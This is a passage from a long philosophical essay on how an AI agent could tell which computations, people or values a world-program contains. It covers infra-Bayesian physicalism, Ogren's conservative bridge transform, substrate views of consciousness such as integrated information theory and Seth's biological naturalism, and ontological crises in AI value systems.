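| Lamp world | 0, {0}, off | (0, off) fits | Discarded | Yes |
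| Lamp world | 0, {0, 1}, off | (0, off) fits | (1, off) does not fit | No |
| Bare world, result unknown | 0, {0}, φ | (0, φ) fits | Discarded | Yes |
| Bare world, result unknown | 0, {0, 1}, φ | (0, φ) fits | (1, φ) fits | Yes |
| Bare world, result known | 0, {0}, φ | (0, φ) fits | Discarded | Yes |
| Bare world, result known | 0, {0, 1}, φ | (0, φ) fits | (1, φ) does not fit | No |

Triples in which the result is 1 behave the same way under the first two hypotheses. They fail immediately under the third, because the pair (1, φ) cannot have weight.

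The lamp world therefore runs the computation, as expected. In the bare world, if the agent doesn't know the result, the computation doesn't have to run, but it might be running, because the transform also allows {0} and {1}. If the agent knows the result, the computation has to run, even though nothing in the world has changed.

The dependence can also be partial. Suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the result is 1, and with probability 0.3 if it is 0. Both distributions give at least 0.3 to "on" and at least 0.1 to "off", so they overlap by 0.4. Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap is the highest probability the transform allows for the computation not running. If the lamp behaved the same whatever the result, the overlap would be 1.

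### Files, ciphers and recordings

This test gives plausible answers in some cases that were a problem for decodings. One was the disk file containing the complete program for a mind that nobody ever runs. Under Kosoy and Appel's test, the file doesn't count as running the program as long as the agent hasn't worked out what the program would do, because the text on the disk would be the same whatever the program's result.

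A mind running in encrypted form counts, however long decryption would take, provided that a different run would have produced different encrypted states. So the theory needs no limit on the decoder's computation, and a mind doesn't count less for being hard to find.

A recording can also count as running a computation. If a film of someone's drowning would have been different had the computation gone differently, a world that contains the film runs the computation. A randomly printed film that happens to match doesn't count. The theory requires only that the world depend on the computation's result, however that result came about, so anyone who thinks each state must produce the next will find it too generous. An agent that wanted happy lives could fill a library with accurate records of them, though it would need only one record of each, since identical copies make no difference in this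 theory.

### More computation is never worse

In the bare world, the transform allowed both {0, 1} and {0}. Similarly, under every hypothesis, if a triple (γ, α, φ) passes the test, so does any triple with the same γ and φ and a smaller α that still contains γ. Shrinking α only makes the test discard more weight, and Θ contains every contribution with smaller weights. The agent can therefore never be certain that a computation isn't running, though it can be certain that one is.

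Suppose running the computation amounts to a drowning, with a loss of 50, and not running it has a loss of 0. In the lamp world, the loss is 50. In the bare world with the result unknown, the computation might be running, so the worst-case loss is also 50. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer the bare world and would not spend anything to prevent the drowning.

If the computation is a joyful moment, the agent does have a preference. If a world's loss is 0 when the moment occurs and 100 when it doesn't, the lamp world has a loss of 0 and the bare world has a worst-case loss of 100, so the agent will build the lamp.

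Kosoy and Appel show that this asymmetry is general. For any loss function, we can replace the loss for each α with the highest loss among α and the smaller sets that still contain γ, and the agent will evaluate every policy exactly as before. It can therefore only act on preferences under which running more computations is never worse, a restriction they call the monotonicity principle.

The consequences are hard to accept. Destroying everything is always the worst outcome, and creating a separate world can never do harm, however miserable its inhabitants are. For a selfish agent, nothing is worse than death. The agent can still prefer a happy life to a miserable one if it has to choose, but adding a miserable life to a happy one can't make things worse.

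Kosoy gave Filan a reason for expecting such a principle. We can always describe a world in more detail, and the detail may include computations that we hadn't noticed. For all we know, something smaller than quantum fields encodes many suffering people. We therefore shouldn't be certain that a computation isn't running, but this uncertainty is a poor reason to stop trying to prevent suffering that we know about. The agent stops only because it always plans for the worst case.

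Kosoy and Appel were unsure what to make of the principle and listed four possibilities. They thought the most plausible was that a perfect physicalist must obey it, but humans are not perfect physicalists. The formalism might also be flawed, or people who seem to prefer death to suffering might really be expressing some doubt that death is the end. The last possibility was to accept the principle along with its odd consequences.

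They also argued that the principle might do little harm in practice. Their example is an agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life, like the one in Kosoy's earlier work. There, the universal prior determined how much each decoding counted. Here, the agent starts with a loss function on complete histories of the grid and extends it to any world as follows:

1. Take finite pieces of possible grid histories. Each piece must include everything in its own past that affects it.
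2. A piece is real if every element of α agrees that the rules of the game lead from its earlier cells to its later ones.
3. For each real piece, find the worst complete history that could continue it.
4. The loss of the world is the lowest of these worst losses.

If an AI used a person's own preferences in this way, Kosoy and Appel expect it would usually choose well. One exception is when it can only choose between destroying everything and something worse, though they say something has already gone badly wrong by then. Another is when the AI creates several separate worlds, some good and some bad, since only the best one affects the loss. They think an AI usually has no incentive to do this, but they mention one that serves several people and makes a world for each, in which case Alice's world might contain atrocities against a copy of Bob.

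Their list leaves out a more ordinary case, an AI that runs detailed simulations to help it plan. A simulated world is separate from the AI's own in the relevant sense, so a simulation full of misery adds nothing to the loss unless the person's preferences already penalise the computer that runs it. A theory meant to specify values should not rely on such choices being rare.

### Ogren's conservative transform

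Ogren removes the monotonicity principle with a second transform, and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. The original, which Ogren calls the liberal bridge transform, includes every contribution that passes the test. The conservative bridge transform starts from those contributions and then:

1. keeps only the maximal ones, which are roughly those from which no weight can move to a larger α without failing the test;
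2. applies every map s to them, discarding weight as before, and adds the results;
3. adds all mixtures, their limits and all contributions with smaller weights.

In the bare world with the result unknown, the weight on {0} can move to {0, 1}, so only {0, 1} remains and the computation definitely doesn't run. In the lamp world the weight can't move, so the computation still runs. The drowning now has a loss of 50 in the lamp world and 0 in the bare world, and the agent will try to prevent the drowning.

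Kosoy describes the new rule as assuming that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. A mixture of two of the resulting hypotheses is also a valid hypothesis, and so is their overlap. The hypotheses also satisfy the intuitive principle that if a world runs one computation only when another outputs 0, it must run the other computation, at least in part, to determine whether it outputs 0.

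Kosoy and Appel had already considered keeping only the maximal contributions, but they rejected this shortcut because it spoils how the transform responds to new information. Ogren's counterexample amounts to comparing the bare world with and without knowledge of the result. Learning that the result is 0 narrows the agent's hypothesis, and narrowing a hypothesis should never add a possibility. But the agent goes from being certain that the computation doesn't run to being certain that it does, and the worst-case loss from the drowning rises from 0 to 50.

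A more detailed description of the physical world can have the same effect. Suppose an agent knows about the lamp world but leaves the lamp out of its description. The description then has a single physical state, and the conservative transform implies that nobody is drowning. Once the agent adds the lamp, the transform implies that somebody is. Under the liberal transform, the coarse description leaves open whether anybody is drowning, and the detailed one settles it.

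This drawback matters more for values than for most other purposes. An agent that described a farm only by how many tonnes of meat it produced would be certain that the farm contained no suffering. Under the liberal transform, the agent could not rule out suffering anywhere, and so could not act against it. It would be better to assign some probability to computations that the current description misses. Neither transform does this, but the designer could perhaps do it by including more detailed hypotheses, each with its own probability.

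The change also affects the theory's application to physics. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the framework, which it calls "still somewhat tentative", to outline an interpretation of quantum mechanics based on computation. In the approach, as Kosoy explained to Filan, every measurable quantity has a value, with the usual quantum probabilities, but how the values of different quantities are related is completely uncertain. Because of monotonicity, the worst case is then the one in which the fewest computations run. Ogren notes that several of the proofs use monotonicity, so someone would have to check which results still hold without it.

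### The same world, different verdicts

Even under the conservative transform, a computation counts as running if the agent already knows its result. If we know that the parity machine's run on 1, 0, 1, 1 ends in B, and we include this in the hypothesis, then the clock runs the parity machine after all, and so does an empty world. An agent that knew every mathematical fact would conclude that every world runs every computation. This is Putnam's conclusion, reached through the agent's mathematical knowledge instead of strange decodings.

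Kosoy and Appel give a partial answer to this problem. An agent that has learned a result is part of the world, and its memory would be different if the result were different. The world therefore depends on the result, and a second agent that knows what the first has learned should agree that it does. Ogren builds a similar idea into the definition of a valid hypothesis, which cannot include the fact that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something somewhere computes 7 × 9.

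This view works when an agent judges its own world and has itself worked out the computation's result. It works less well if the designer put the result into the agent's hypotheses in advance, since these may include worlds where nobody knows the result. Dai's agent can ignore many of those worlds because it cannot affect them. But Dai lets the value of one world depend on what happens in another, so a computation that counts as running only because the designer knew its result could still change the agent's choice.

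Someone might also learn a result by a shortcut, such as proving that a simulated person would answer "yes" to a question without simulating anything like the person's thoughts. If the program's only output is that answer, writing the answer down is enough for the world to run the program. We could avoid this by giving value only to programs that output every detail of an experience. Ogren points out that one can know that an experience would be unpleasant without computing exactly how, and in that case the full computation doesn't run.

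The verdict also depends on the kind of uncertainty the agent has. Suppose the agent in the bare world gives each result a probability of exactly 0.5. Θ then contains only this distribution and contributions with smaller weights. Consider a contribution with a total weight of 1 that puts 0.2 on the triple (1, {0, 1}, φ). The map that sends both results to 0 would add this 0.2 to the 0.5 already on 0, making 0.7, but no contribution in Θ puts more than 0.5 on 0. The same argument rules out any weight on {0, 1}, so the computation runs in every contribution with a total weight of 1.

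Kosoy says that this happens to ordinary probability distributions in general, with more or less every program always running, and that this is why the theory needs sets. With the conservative transform, the agent that gives even odds assigns the drowning a loss of 50 in the bare world, while the agent that is completely uncertain assigns it 0. Since neither agent knows the result and their worlds are physically the same, it is hard to see why someone's existence should depend on whether an agent gives even odds.

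Uncertainty about the physical world can remove the requirement that a computation run. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a lamp shows the result of a computation or the opposite, and the coin leaves no trace. The lamp depends on the result however the coin lands. But if the agent mixes the two cases with equal weight, the lamp is on half the time whatever the result, and the transform allows {0, 1} with full weight, so the computation need not run. If we add the coin to the physical state, the transform once again requires the computation to run.

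For Dai's agent, the most important uncertainty is about how programs are related. A world-program P is itself a computation. Let φ be its execution history, so the hypothesis is that φ is whatever P produces. Let Q be a program that represents somebody living in that world, and suppose that P and Q each have two possible outputs, so Γ = {00, 01, 10, 11}, with P's output written first. If the agent knows nothing about how P and Q are related, a history of 0 is compatible with both 00 and 01, so the world runs P but need not run Q. If the agent knows that the two outputs always match, only 00 is compatible, and the world has to run both.

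To detect people in a world-program, then, the agent must already know how the program's history is related to what those people do, and that knowledge serves as a decoding. The theory does add a restriction, because it excludes decodings that are true only by virtue of the result itself. We can show that the switch matches the parity machine by comparing their rules, without working out any run, whereas we can show that reading 4 on the clock means B only by working out that the run ends in B. But an agent that lacks the relevant mathematical knowledge will find nobody in a world full of people, and with the conservative transform it will be certain that nobody is there.

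### Which computations matter

The theory is about which computations a world runs, so it addresses m(c, P) but doesn't specify V. Kosoy gave Filan some examples of how to choose V. A selfish agent cares about its own program receiving pleasant inputs. An agent that wants paperclips needs a model of physics in which paperclips are defined, and wants the world to run simulations based on that model that contain many paperclips. An agent that cares about others looks for programs that represent people, or perhaps one that represents a whole society.

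These preferences do not distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it. Someone who wanted chairs if classical physics was true and sofas otherwise could not express that preference in this theory. Kosoy regards this as a commitment of the theory that some will find objectionable and others liberating. For those who think minds depend on a particular physical property, the theory omits what matters.

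Someone who accepts the commitment still has to identify the programs. Kosoy and Appel suggest that our preferences rely on a "theory of people" implicit in our brains, just as a preference for diamonds relies on some theory of physics. They don't say how to extract it. Programs are also very exact, so if V assigns value to one program for a person's brain, it has to assign a similar value to all the programs that differ from it only in ways that don't matter, and somebody has to decide which differences matter.

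One advantage of the theory is that every agent's loss function has the same domain, pairs of γ and α. Kosoy's research plan, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), points out that if agents define their preferences by what they observe, we can't ask whether two agents with different senses want the same thing. With a common domain, an AI could in principle adopt a person's loss function without translating it.

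Kosoy's proposal for aligning AI with human values depends on this view. It was first called PreDCA, then Physicalist Superimitation, and more recently Computational Superimitation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes it as a hypothesized protocol that would reliably learn the user's values and act on them, so V would come from the user. The funding proposal *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* presents it as one candidate for a protocol that researchers could prove to work under clear assumptions. Kosoy has said that building an AI on it would require a much more developed theory and tests on smaller models.

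Since humans may not be physicalists, Kosoy has also sketched a version in which the AI treats its user as a privileged observer. Each hypothesis then includes a map from physical states to the user's actions and observations. The AI can have any preferences about those actions and observations, and can count some experiences as worse than nothing. But this version brings back the translation rules that the theory was supposed to eliminate, now for the user's senses instead of the AI's.

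### What the agent can learn

The agent must also be able to learn which hypotheses are true, and nobody has proved that it can do this well. Kosoy told Filan that the 2021 work contains no proofs about how much the agent would lose while learning. The ideas suggest only simple guarantees. For example, if a harmless experiment could reveal which world the agent is in, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. Now that monotonicity has been dealt with, Ogren considers the lack of a connection to learning theory the biggest problem.

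This is difficult partly because learning requires an agent to trust its memory. In Dai's theory, an agent's choice also governs copies of it that someone simulates with false memories. Under Kosoy and Appel's definition, which they call tentative, an agent is responsible for an action only if the world runs the agent's program on every earlier stage of the memories that led to that action. The new transform removes the monotonicity principle from the agent's values. Kosoy still thinks the principle was right in one respect, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one is not.

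Kosoy has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism, to bring the name closer to the terms academic philosophers use. Kosoy adds that the theory could even be seen as a rejection of physicalism, since it treats a physical theory as meaningless without beliefs about computation. Kosoy has also proposed a definition of learning for the theory. It concerns learning about mathematics, because an agent generally can't learn about the physical world safely when some experiments do permanent damage. One part of the agent runs simulations, another learns from them and writes a program, and a third uses that program to act in the world. Given enough computing time, the agent has to do nearly as well as the best policy.

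Kosoy's definition of learning ignores the side effects of the simulations, including any direct value or harm in running them. Otherwise the agent could not experiment freely, because each experiment might count as a drowning. The definition therefore has to leave out some of the computations that the theory was supposed to help the agent care about.

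## The view that computation is not enough

In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a simulated person counts as much as any other, because the world depends on the same computation whether or not the person is simulated. Many philosophers and neuroscientists reject this because they hold that experience depends on some physical or biological feature that a computation can describe without having, just as a weather program can describe rain without producing any.

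### Simulating a mind and producing one

Searle accepts that a computer could simulate everything a brain does, just as it could simulate the weather, but he denies that running the program would produce a mind. In his best-known argument, the Chinese Room, he imagines carrying out by hand every step of a program for understanding Chinese. He knows no Chinese, and he still wouldn't understand a word after following the program. He concludes that because a program handles symbols according to their form, running it doesn't guarantee that the symbols mean anything to whoever runs it.

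Searle holds that conscious states are higher-level properties of the brain's biology. A brain may share a pattern with a computer, but in his view the pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the neurons or circuits that carry it. Copying the pattern into another material therefore need not reproduce what the neurons produce. Searle notes that his word processor simulates a typewriter very well, yet nobody concludes that typewriters work by running word-processing programs.

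The comparison with weather can't settle whether computation is sufficient for experience. In the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, a commenter points out that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet, but a simulated calculator really does add. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth states the general rule that a simulation is guaranteed to produce what it simulates only if computation is sufficient for it. Computation is sufficient for addition but not for rain, and the dispute is over whether experience is more like addition or rain in this respect.

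Kanai and Ma (2026) conclude in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that anyone who denies that a simulation has experiences must identify a relevant structure that the simulation lacks. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory is an attempt to identify such a structure.

### Integrated information

The theory starts from properties that its supporters think every experience has, such as being a unified whole, and looks for physical systems with matching properties. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), it describes what a physical system can do to itself, not an abstract computation. Its main quantity is Φ, which has nothing to do with the set of physical states that goes by the same letter in the bridge transform. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information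 Theory*, outline the calculation:

1. Describe the system as units that are each on or off, and list the probability of every transition between its overall states.
2. Take a set of units in its current state, and measure how specifically that state picks out an earlier and a later state of the same set.
3. Cut the set into parts in whatever way makes the least difference, and measure how much the cut removes. The result is φs. If some cut removes nothing, φs is 0.
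4. Find the set with the highest φs, trying coarser units as well as the smallest ones. This set is a complex. Put it aside and repeat with the units that remain.
5. Within a complex, find every group of units that has causes and effects as a whole, and every overlap among those causes and effects. Each has its own amount of integrated information, and Φ is the sum of these amounts.

According to the theory, Φ is how much experience a complex has, and the arrangement of groups and overlaps is what the experience is like. A utility function based on the theory would apply V to these arrangements instead of to computations.

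In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to a small system and to a computer that simulates it. The system's four units form a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer has 117 units and correctly computes each step of the simulation in eight updates. But as a whole it has a φs of 0, and it splits into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6.

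This result hardly changes when the computer simulates a different system. A new program changes what the computer stores but not how its parts affect one another, and most of that influence still passes through a few central components. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer might simulate the neurons in our brains without having our experiences. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch compare this with gravity, since a simulated star doesn't bend space-time around the computer. They say that to find out whether a computer is conscious, we should analyse its transistors and not the neurons it simulates.

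The theory doesn't require biology. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious if its causal structure were close enough to ours. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticises what the theory implies about computers, using variations on the thought experiment in which artificial parts gradually replace a brain's neurons. According to the theory, experience can survive each replacement if the new part has the same connections as the old one. But if an ordinary computer then took over the work of all the parts, the experience would disappear, although the person would go on describing it as before.

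The theory also creates a problem for Dai's agent. It implies that a silent neuron contributes to experience as long as it could fire, while a disabled neuron does not. The agent could therefore change how much someone suffers by disabling neurons that were going to stay silent anyway. Chalmers's counterfactuals create the same loophole, since they let the agent do this by cutting idle connections.

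### Living matter

Seth defends a form of biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He first argues that what a brain does is hard to separate from what it is. Some neurons seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, so their signals are also part of their metabolism. Nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons, passes freely through cell membranes, so artificial neurons would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Designers separate a computer's software from its hardware, but evolution had no reason to do the same for brains.

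He then tries to explain why life should matter to experience. In his account, the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the errors. Many of these predictions concern the body and serve to keep it alive, which would explain why emotions feel good or bad. Self-maintenance also goes on in every cell. Cells are autopoietic, meaning that they continually rebuild their own components and the boundary around them, unlike computers and factories, which make things other than themselves.

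Critics doubt that this identifies the missing feature. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), objects that it is often unclear which property animals have that computers lack, or why that property matters.

Seth's examples show that a simulation without metabolism would probably get the firing of neurons wrong, but not that a simulation with metabolism would lack experience. Kanai and Ma point out that simulated water might do everything in its own domain that water does in ours, such as dissolving simulated salt, so it doesn't matter that the computer stays dry. Seth answers that a simulated storm feels wet to a simulated person only if computation is already enough for feeling. He is right, but a simulated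 person feels nothing only if computation is not enough, so the example doesn't help either side.

### Base-level people and simulated people

These arguments compare a brain with a computer in the same physical universe. In a world-program, both are patterns in the execution history. Suppose a program P moves molecules around according to laws like ours. Ann has a brain made of these molecules. Elsewhere in P, a computer, also made of molecules, simulates Ben's brain. Ann is a base-level person, because P's laws apply directly to the parts of her brain. Ben is a simulated person, because P's laws apply directly only to the parts of the computer.

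Someone who holds a substrate view, that experience depends on what a thing is made of, can count Ann and exclude Ben. P is a hypothesis about what the world is, so if P is true, Ann is made of real molecules rather than simulated ones.

An agent that is sure of this view will be indifferent to any suffering in its own simulations. An agent that is less sure may replace Ann with simulations, which its designer would like even less. Suppose it gives Ben a 30% chance of being conscious and can run a hundred people like him on the resources that Ann needs. It will then expect 0.3 × 100 = 30 times as much value from the simulations as from Ann.

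The view also needs a way to tell the levels apart. Let P′ be a program that imitates an ordinary computer and has that computer run P. The same molecules move in the same way, but P′ applies its instructions directly to the imitated computer's memory. If the base level is whatever a program's instructions apply to directly, Ann is a person in P but not in P′, even though her life is the same in both.

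Even P may not contain anyone. The universal prior assumes a machine that runs the programs, and the standard textbook machine changes one symbol at a time. If we calculated φs for the parts of that machine, we would probably get the same kind of result as for the 117-unit computer, in which case no world-program would contain anyone.

The obvious reply is to ignore the machinery and look at the molecules. But if we can ignore the imitated computer in P′ to find Ann, we need a reason not to ignore the computer in P to find Ben. One possible reason is that the molecules account for everything that happens in P′ except the imitated computer's bookkeeping, while Ben's neurons account for very little of what happens in P. We could then ignore a layer of machinery only when the world contains nothing except that machinery and what it runs. But this rule would imply that adding a pebble to P′,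 outside the imitated computer, deprives everyone inside of their experiences.

Time is another difficulty. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* reports Seth's observation that a computation stays the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between its steps, whereas biological time is physical and continuous. A world-program specifies the order of its steps but not how long they take. If a long enough pause would interrupt Ann's experience, we can't tell from P whether she has any. The defender of a substrate view has to say that time for Ann is whatever her own clocks measure, but one could say the same about Ben.

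### C-fibres in any matter

Even if we have settled on the right level, the agent still has to recognise the right physical feature. This is also a decoding problem because, as Tomasik points out, one can mentally carve C-fibres out of any matter. Requiring C-fibres to contain carbon, hydrogen and so on doesn't solve it. The essay on Reducing Suffering explains that we could still find them in a muscle by using a mapping that puts its atoms in the right places. Such strained readings seem to fail only if we require the atoms to be in those places already.

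In our own world, anyone applying this strict definition can rely on chemists to identify carbon. In an execution history, carbon isn't labelled, and there may be no obvious spatial locations either. A pattern of bits can count as carbon only if it behaves as carbon does, and we need a decoding to see whether it does.

This makes substrate views less distinctive than they first appear. Tomasik argues that theories about physical composition are really functionalism at a very fine level of detail. Seth allows that properties which seem intrinsic to living matter might turn out to be patterns of organisation at a finer level. In a world-program they must be, because it contains only states and rules. The substrate view then amounts to requiring more detail. This makes false positives harder to produce, since a decoding has to match the chemistry as well as the signals, but it helps little when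 the laws are unfamiliar.

Seth doesn't insist on carbon, so an agent that used his view could search other worlds for anything that rebuilds itself and maintains a boundary. It would have to decide whether gliders in the Game of Life count, since they re-form from new cells every four steps. If the simulation on Ben's computer is detailed enough, the agent would also find the simulated cells there, because they rebuild their simulated parts. Seth could reply that a living thing has to rebuild its material parts, but then the agent would need to know which level is the material one.

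Integrated information theory seems better suited to unfamiliar laws, because it needs only units and transition probabilities. Marshall and colleagues apply it to four units that follow Rule 110, a simple cellular automaton. But Φ depends on how we choose the units. Suppose two bits, x and y, swap values at every step. Each affects the other, so every cut between them removes something, and φs is above 0. We can re-encode them as we did when testing Chalmers's separate parts, so that a equals x, and b is 1 exactly when x and y differ. Swapping x and y doesn't change whether they differ, so b never changes. The new value of a is the old value of y, which is a flipped if b is 1, and a unchanged otherwise. So b affects a, but a doesn't affect b. Cutting the influence of a on b therefore removes nothing, and the pair's φs is 0.

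The theory compares coarser and finer units, but it takes the finest ones as given. In a laboratory, we can defend a choice of units by showing that we can manipulate them separately. In a program, we can edit a and b as easily as x and y, so the agent needs a rule for choosing units. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) shows that the agent can't avoid this choice by looking only at what happens. The paper describes systems that do the same job and go through equivalent sequences of states but have different complexes and causal structures.

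### Only a concrete universe

One might reply that no program contains pain, any more than a map contains water, and that only a concrete universe can contain anything of value. Kanai and Ma would partly agree. They think a simulation could be conscious, but they require a real physical system whose states cause one another, not just a description of one.

Dai's agent can accept this view without much trouble. It can treat P as a description of a universe and assign P the value of that universe. It can also assign each program a probability that a matching universe exists, which is one way to understand the probability distribution in the simple form of Dai's theory. Tegmark's hypothesis would make this probability 1 for every program. Either way, the agent still has to work out from P whether the universe it describes would contain people, so the decoding problem remains.

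A more radical version of the reply is that a program captures only the structure of a universe, while experience depends on what has that structure. Two universes could then match the same program exactly, though only one contains anyone who feels anything. No rule that uses only programs and their histories could distinguish them. Continuity might be one feature that programs leave out. Seth notes that digital computers can only approximate some continuous processes. If experience requires exact continuity, perhaps none of the agent's hypotheses describes a world with anyone in it.

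The agent could still act sensibly under this view. Let q be the probability that a universe that matches the program has whatever experience requires. Suppose one world would be worth 80 if its people were conscious, and another 50. If q is 0.5 for both, their expected values are 40 and 25, so the first is still better. Whenever q is the same for every program, it cancels out and the agent can ignore it.

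If q depends on the laws, it can change the decision. With q at 0.3 for the first world and 0.6 for the second, the expected values are 24 and 30, and the agent should choose the second. But such numbers are hard to justify, because ours is the only universe in which we know that anyone is conscious.

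## The view that human concepts must be found in the model

People recognised and cared about one another long before anyone had a theory of implementation, so perhaps an agent doesn't need one either. On this view, the agent should start from concepts people already have, such as "person" and "pain", and look for what they refer to in each world-program. This spares it from deciding which computations a rock performs, but it still needs to know what makes a translation from one model into another correct.

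### A corridor with an extra square

An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new ontology but its utility function covers only the states of the old one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the term and gives the example of an agent that thinks of the world as moving atoms and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. If the agent switches to a quantum theory that doesn't mention atoms, it can no longer tell a good state from a bad one.

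De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. The method translates a utility function as follows:

1. Choose a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a second map that goes the other way.
2. Use the old model to predict the new one. Translate a new state into old states, apply an action there, translate the result back, and compare it with what the new model predicts. Then use the new model to predict the old one in the same way, and compare the observations too.
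3. Score every mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions agree and rises as the prediction gives less probability to what actually happens. Adjust both maps to make the total as low as possible.
4. Give each new state the average value of the old states that φ assigns to it.

In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, but then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a search ten times from random starting points and kept the best maps. The last column below shows the same φ applied to a different goal.

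| New square | Old square it stands for | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still wants it, as it should. The agent that wanted the third square now prefers the fourth, because the fourth is next to the right end, as the third was in the old corridor. It isn't obvious that this agent should accept the change, since the new corridor also has a third square.

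The fit can't be perfect, because the corridors have different lengths. If the agent moves right from the middle of the five squares, it reaches the fourth. The prediction through the old model gives that square a probability of only about 36%, and the right end about 50%.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. It also relies on the agent having the same actions and observations in both models. Most of what we value in a world-program is far from the agent's sensors, and there the method can use little except the order in which states follow one another.

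The method also provides no way to conclude that the old concept no longer applies. Suppose the new model has only one state, in which the agent sees the left end a quarter of the time, the right end a quarter of the time and neither end half the time. The best φ then spreads this state evenly over the four old squares, so the agent that wanted the right end values the new world at 0.25, even though this world has no corridor.

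### Finding a diamond

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, considers an agent that should make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define, since we can count the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, but the designer may not know what carbon ultimately consists of (an unknown substrate). Even a designer who knows exactly what diamond is may not know how to find it in the agent's model (an unknown representation).

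Arbital illustrates the unknown substrate with an agent that has unlimited computing power but considers only universes of indivisible atoms, as in the physics of 1900. Its models represent each atom as a number, with 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atom's bonds. The utility function counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four 6s. The agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. The simplest atomic universe that fits them contains an enormous computer made of atoms, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent therefore tries to make diamond in the universe outside this computer and takes no interest in diamond in ours.

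Dai's agent avoids this mistake because it considers every program, and each program specifies exactly what its world consists of. But the agent still has to find diamond in each one. Arbital gives an extreme example, a program that predicts the agent's observations by simulating a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and works out what the agent will see next. To count diamonds, the utility function would have to find this civilisation and decode its thoughts, which would work only if the civilisation had kept track of diamonds.

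The entry suggests limiting the agent to models written in a language that makes causes and categories visible. Even then, the best model in that language might be a simulation of some other program. The limit would also leave the agent without preferences about programs not written in that language.

A commenter objects that the whole difficulty comes from writing a definition into a fixed ontology, and that this is a bad idea even for diamond. If an agent learns from experience what a word refers to, it can learn in the same way what the word refers to under a new theory of physics. People did roughly this with carbon when they discovered protons. This is a good answer for the world the agent lives in, but the agent has no experience of most of the programs on its list.

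### Looking for goals instead of people

Another option is to look for preferences, which other agents have as well as people. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, does this for worlds that are cellular automata, such as the Game of Life. Preference utilitarians hold that the best world is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. Economists who formalise this idea start with a list of agents and their utility functions, but a grid of cells comes with no such list.

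Oesterheld therefore treats every pattern, on every finite set of cells at every time step, as a possible agent. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a pattern s has the utility function u:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s)

Here u is a utility function, which assigns a value to each complete history of the world. P(u) is higher for simpler utility functions. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have put s where it is. The welfare of s in a history h is the sum of P(u | s) · u(h) over all utility functions u, and the value of h is the total welfare of all the patterns it contains.

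This gives every pattern some utility function, even a rock. Oesterheld expects a meaningless pattern to get almost all its probability from constant utility functions, which value every history equally and so never affect a comparison. Under Bayes' theorem, a rock doesn't count as wanting entropy to increase, because many other patterns serve that goal just as well, and a chooser with that goal probably wouldn't have picked the rock. A goal invented to fit a particular rock is complicated, so it has a low prior.

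We can test this on 1,000 cells that are each on or off at random. Suppose a constant utility function, which represents indifference, takes 10 bits to describe. An indifferent chooser would have picked this pattern with probability 2^−1000, so indifference scores 2^−10 × 2^−1000 = 2^−1010. A chooser who wanted exactly this pattern would certainly have picked it, but that goal takes 1,000 bits to describe, plus perhaps 60 for the place and time, so it scores 2^−1060. Indifference correctly scores higher, by a factor of 2^50.

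If all 1,000 cells are off, the goal that they should be off might take only 80 bits to specify, so it scores 2^−80, while indifference still scores 2^−1010. The empty region therefore almost certainly counts as having the goal of being empty, and that goal is satisfied. By the same reasoning, a crystal would count as having the goal of being a crystal. An agent that maximised total welfare could then do very well by clearing the grid.

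Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison, and the empty region seems to be such an agent. We could exclude goals that are only about the pattern itself, but that would also exclude someone's wish to be happy, which Oesterheld deliberately allows. Oesterheld leaves the distribution P(s | u) open, so we could instead define it to give a pattern credit only for what it does to achieve u. But then we need an account of what a pattern does, which again involves causes and counterfactuals.

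### Ghosts, gliders and strawberries

John Wentworth describes a more general difficulty in the post *The Pointers Problem*. He argues that our values are mostly about latent variables, which a model uses to explain observations but which nobody observes directly. Trees, cars and other people's moods are latent variables in a person's model of the world.

People care about the variables themselves, not their estimates of them. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. If one world contains a genocide in a remote country that the pictures don't show, the AI might conclude that the person objects only to genocides that appear in the news.

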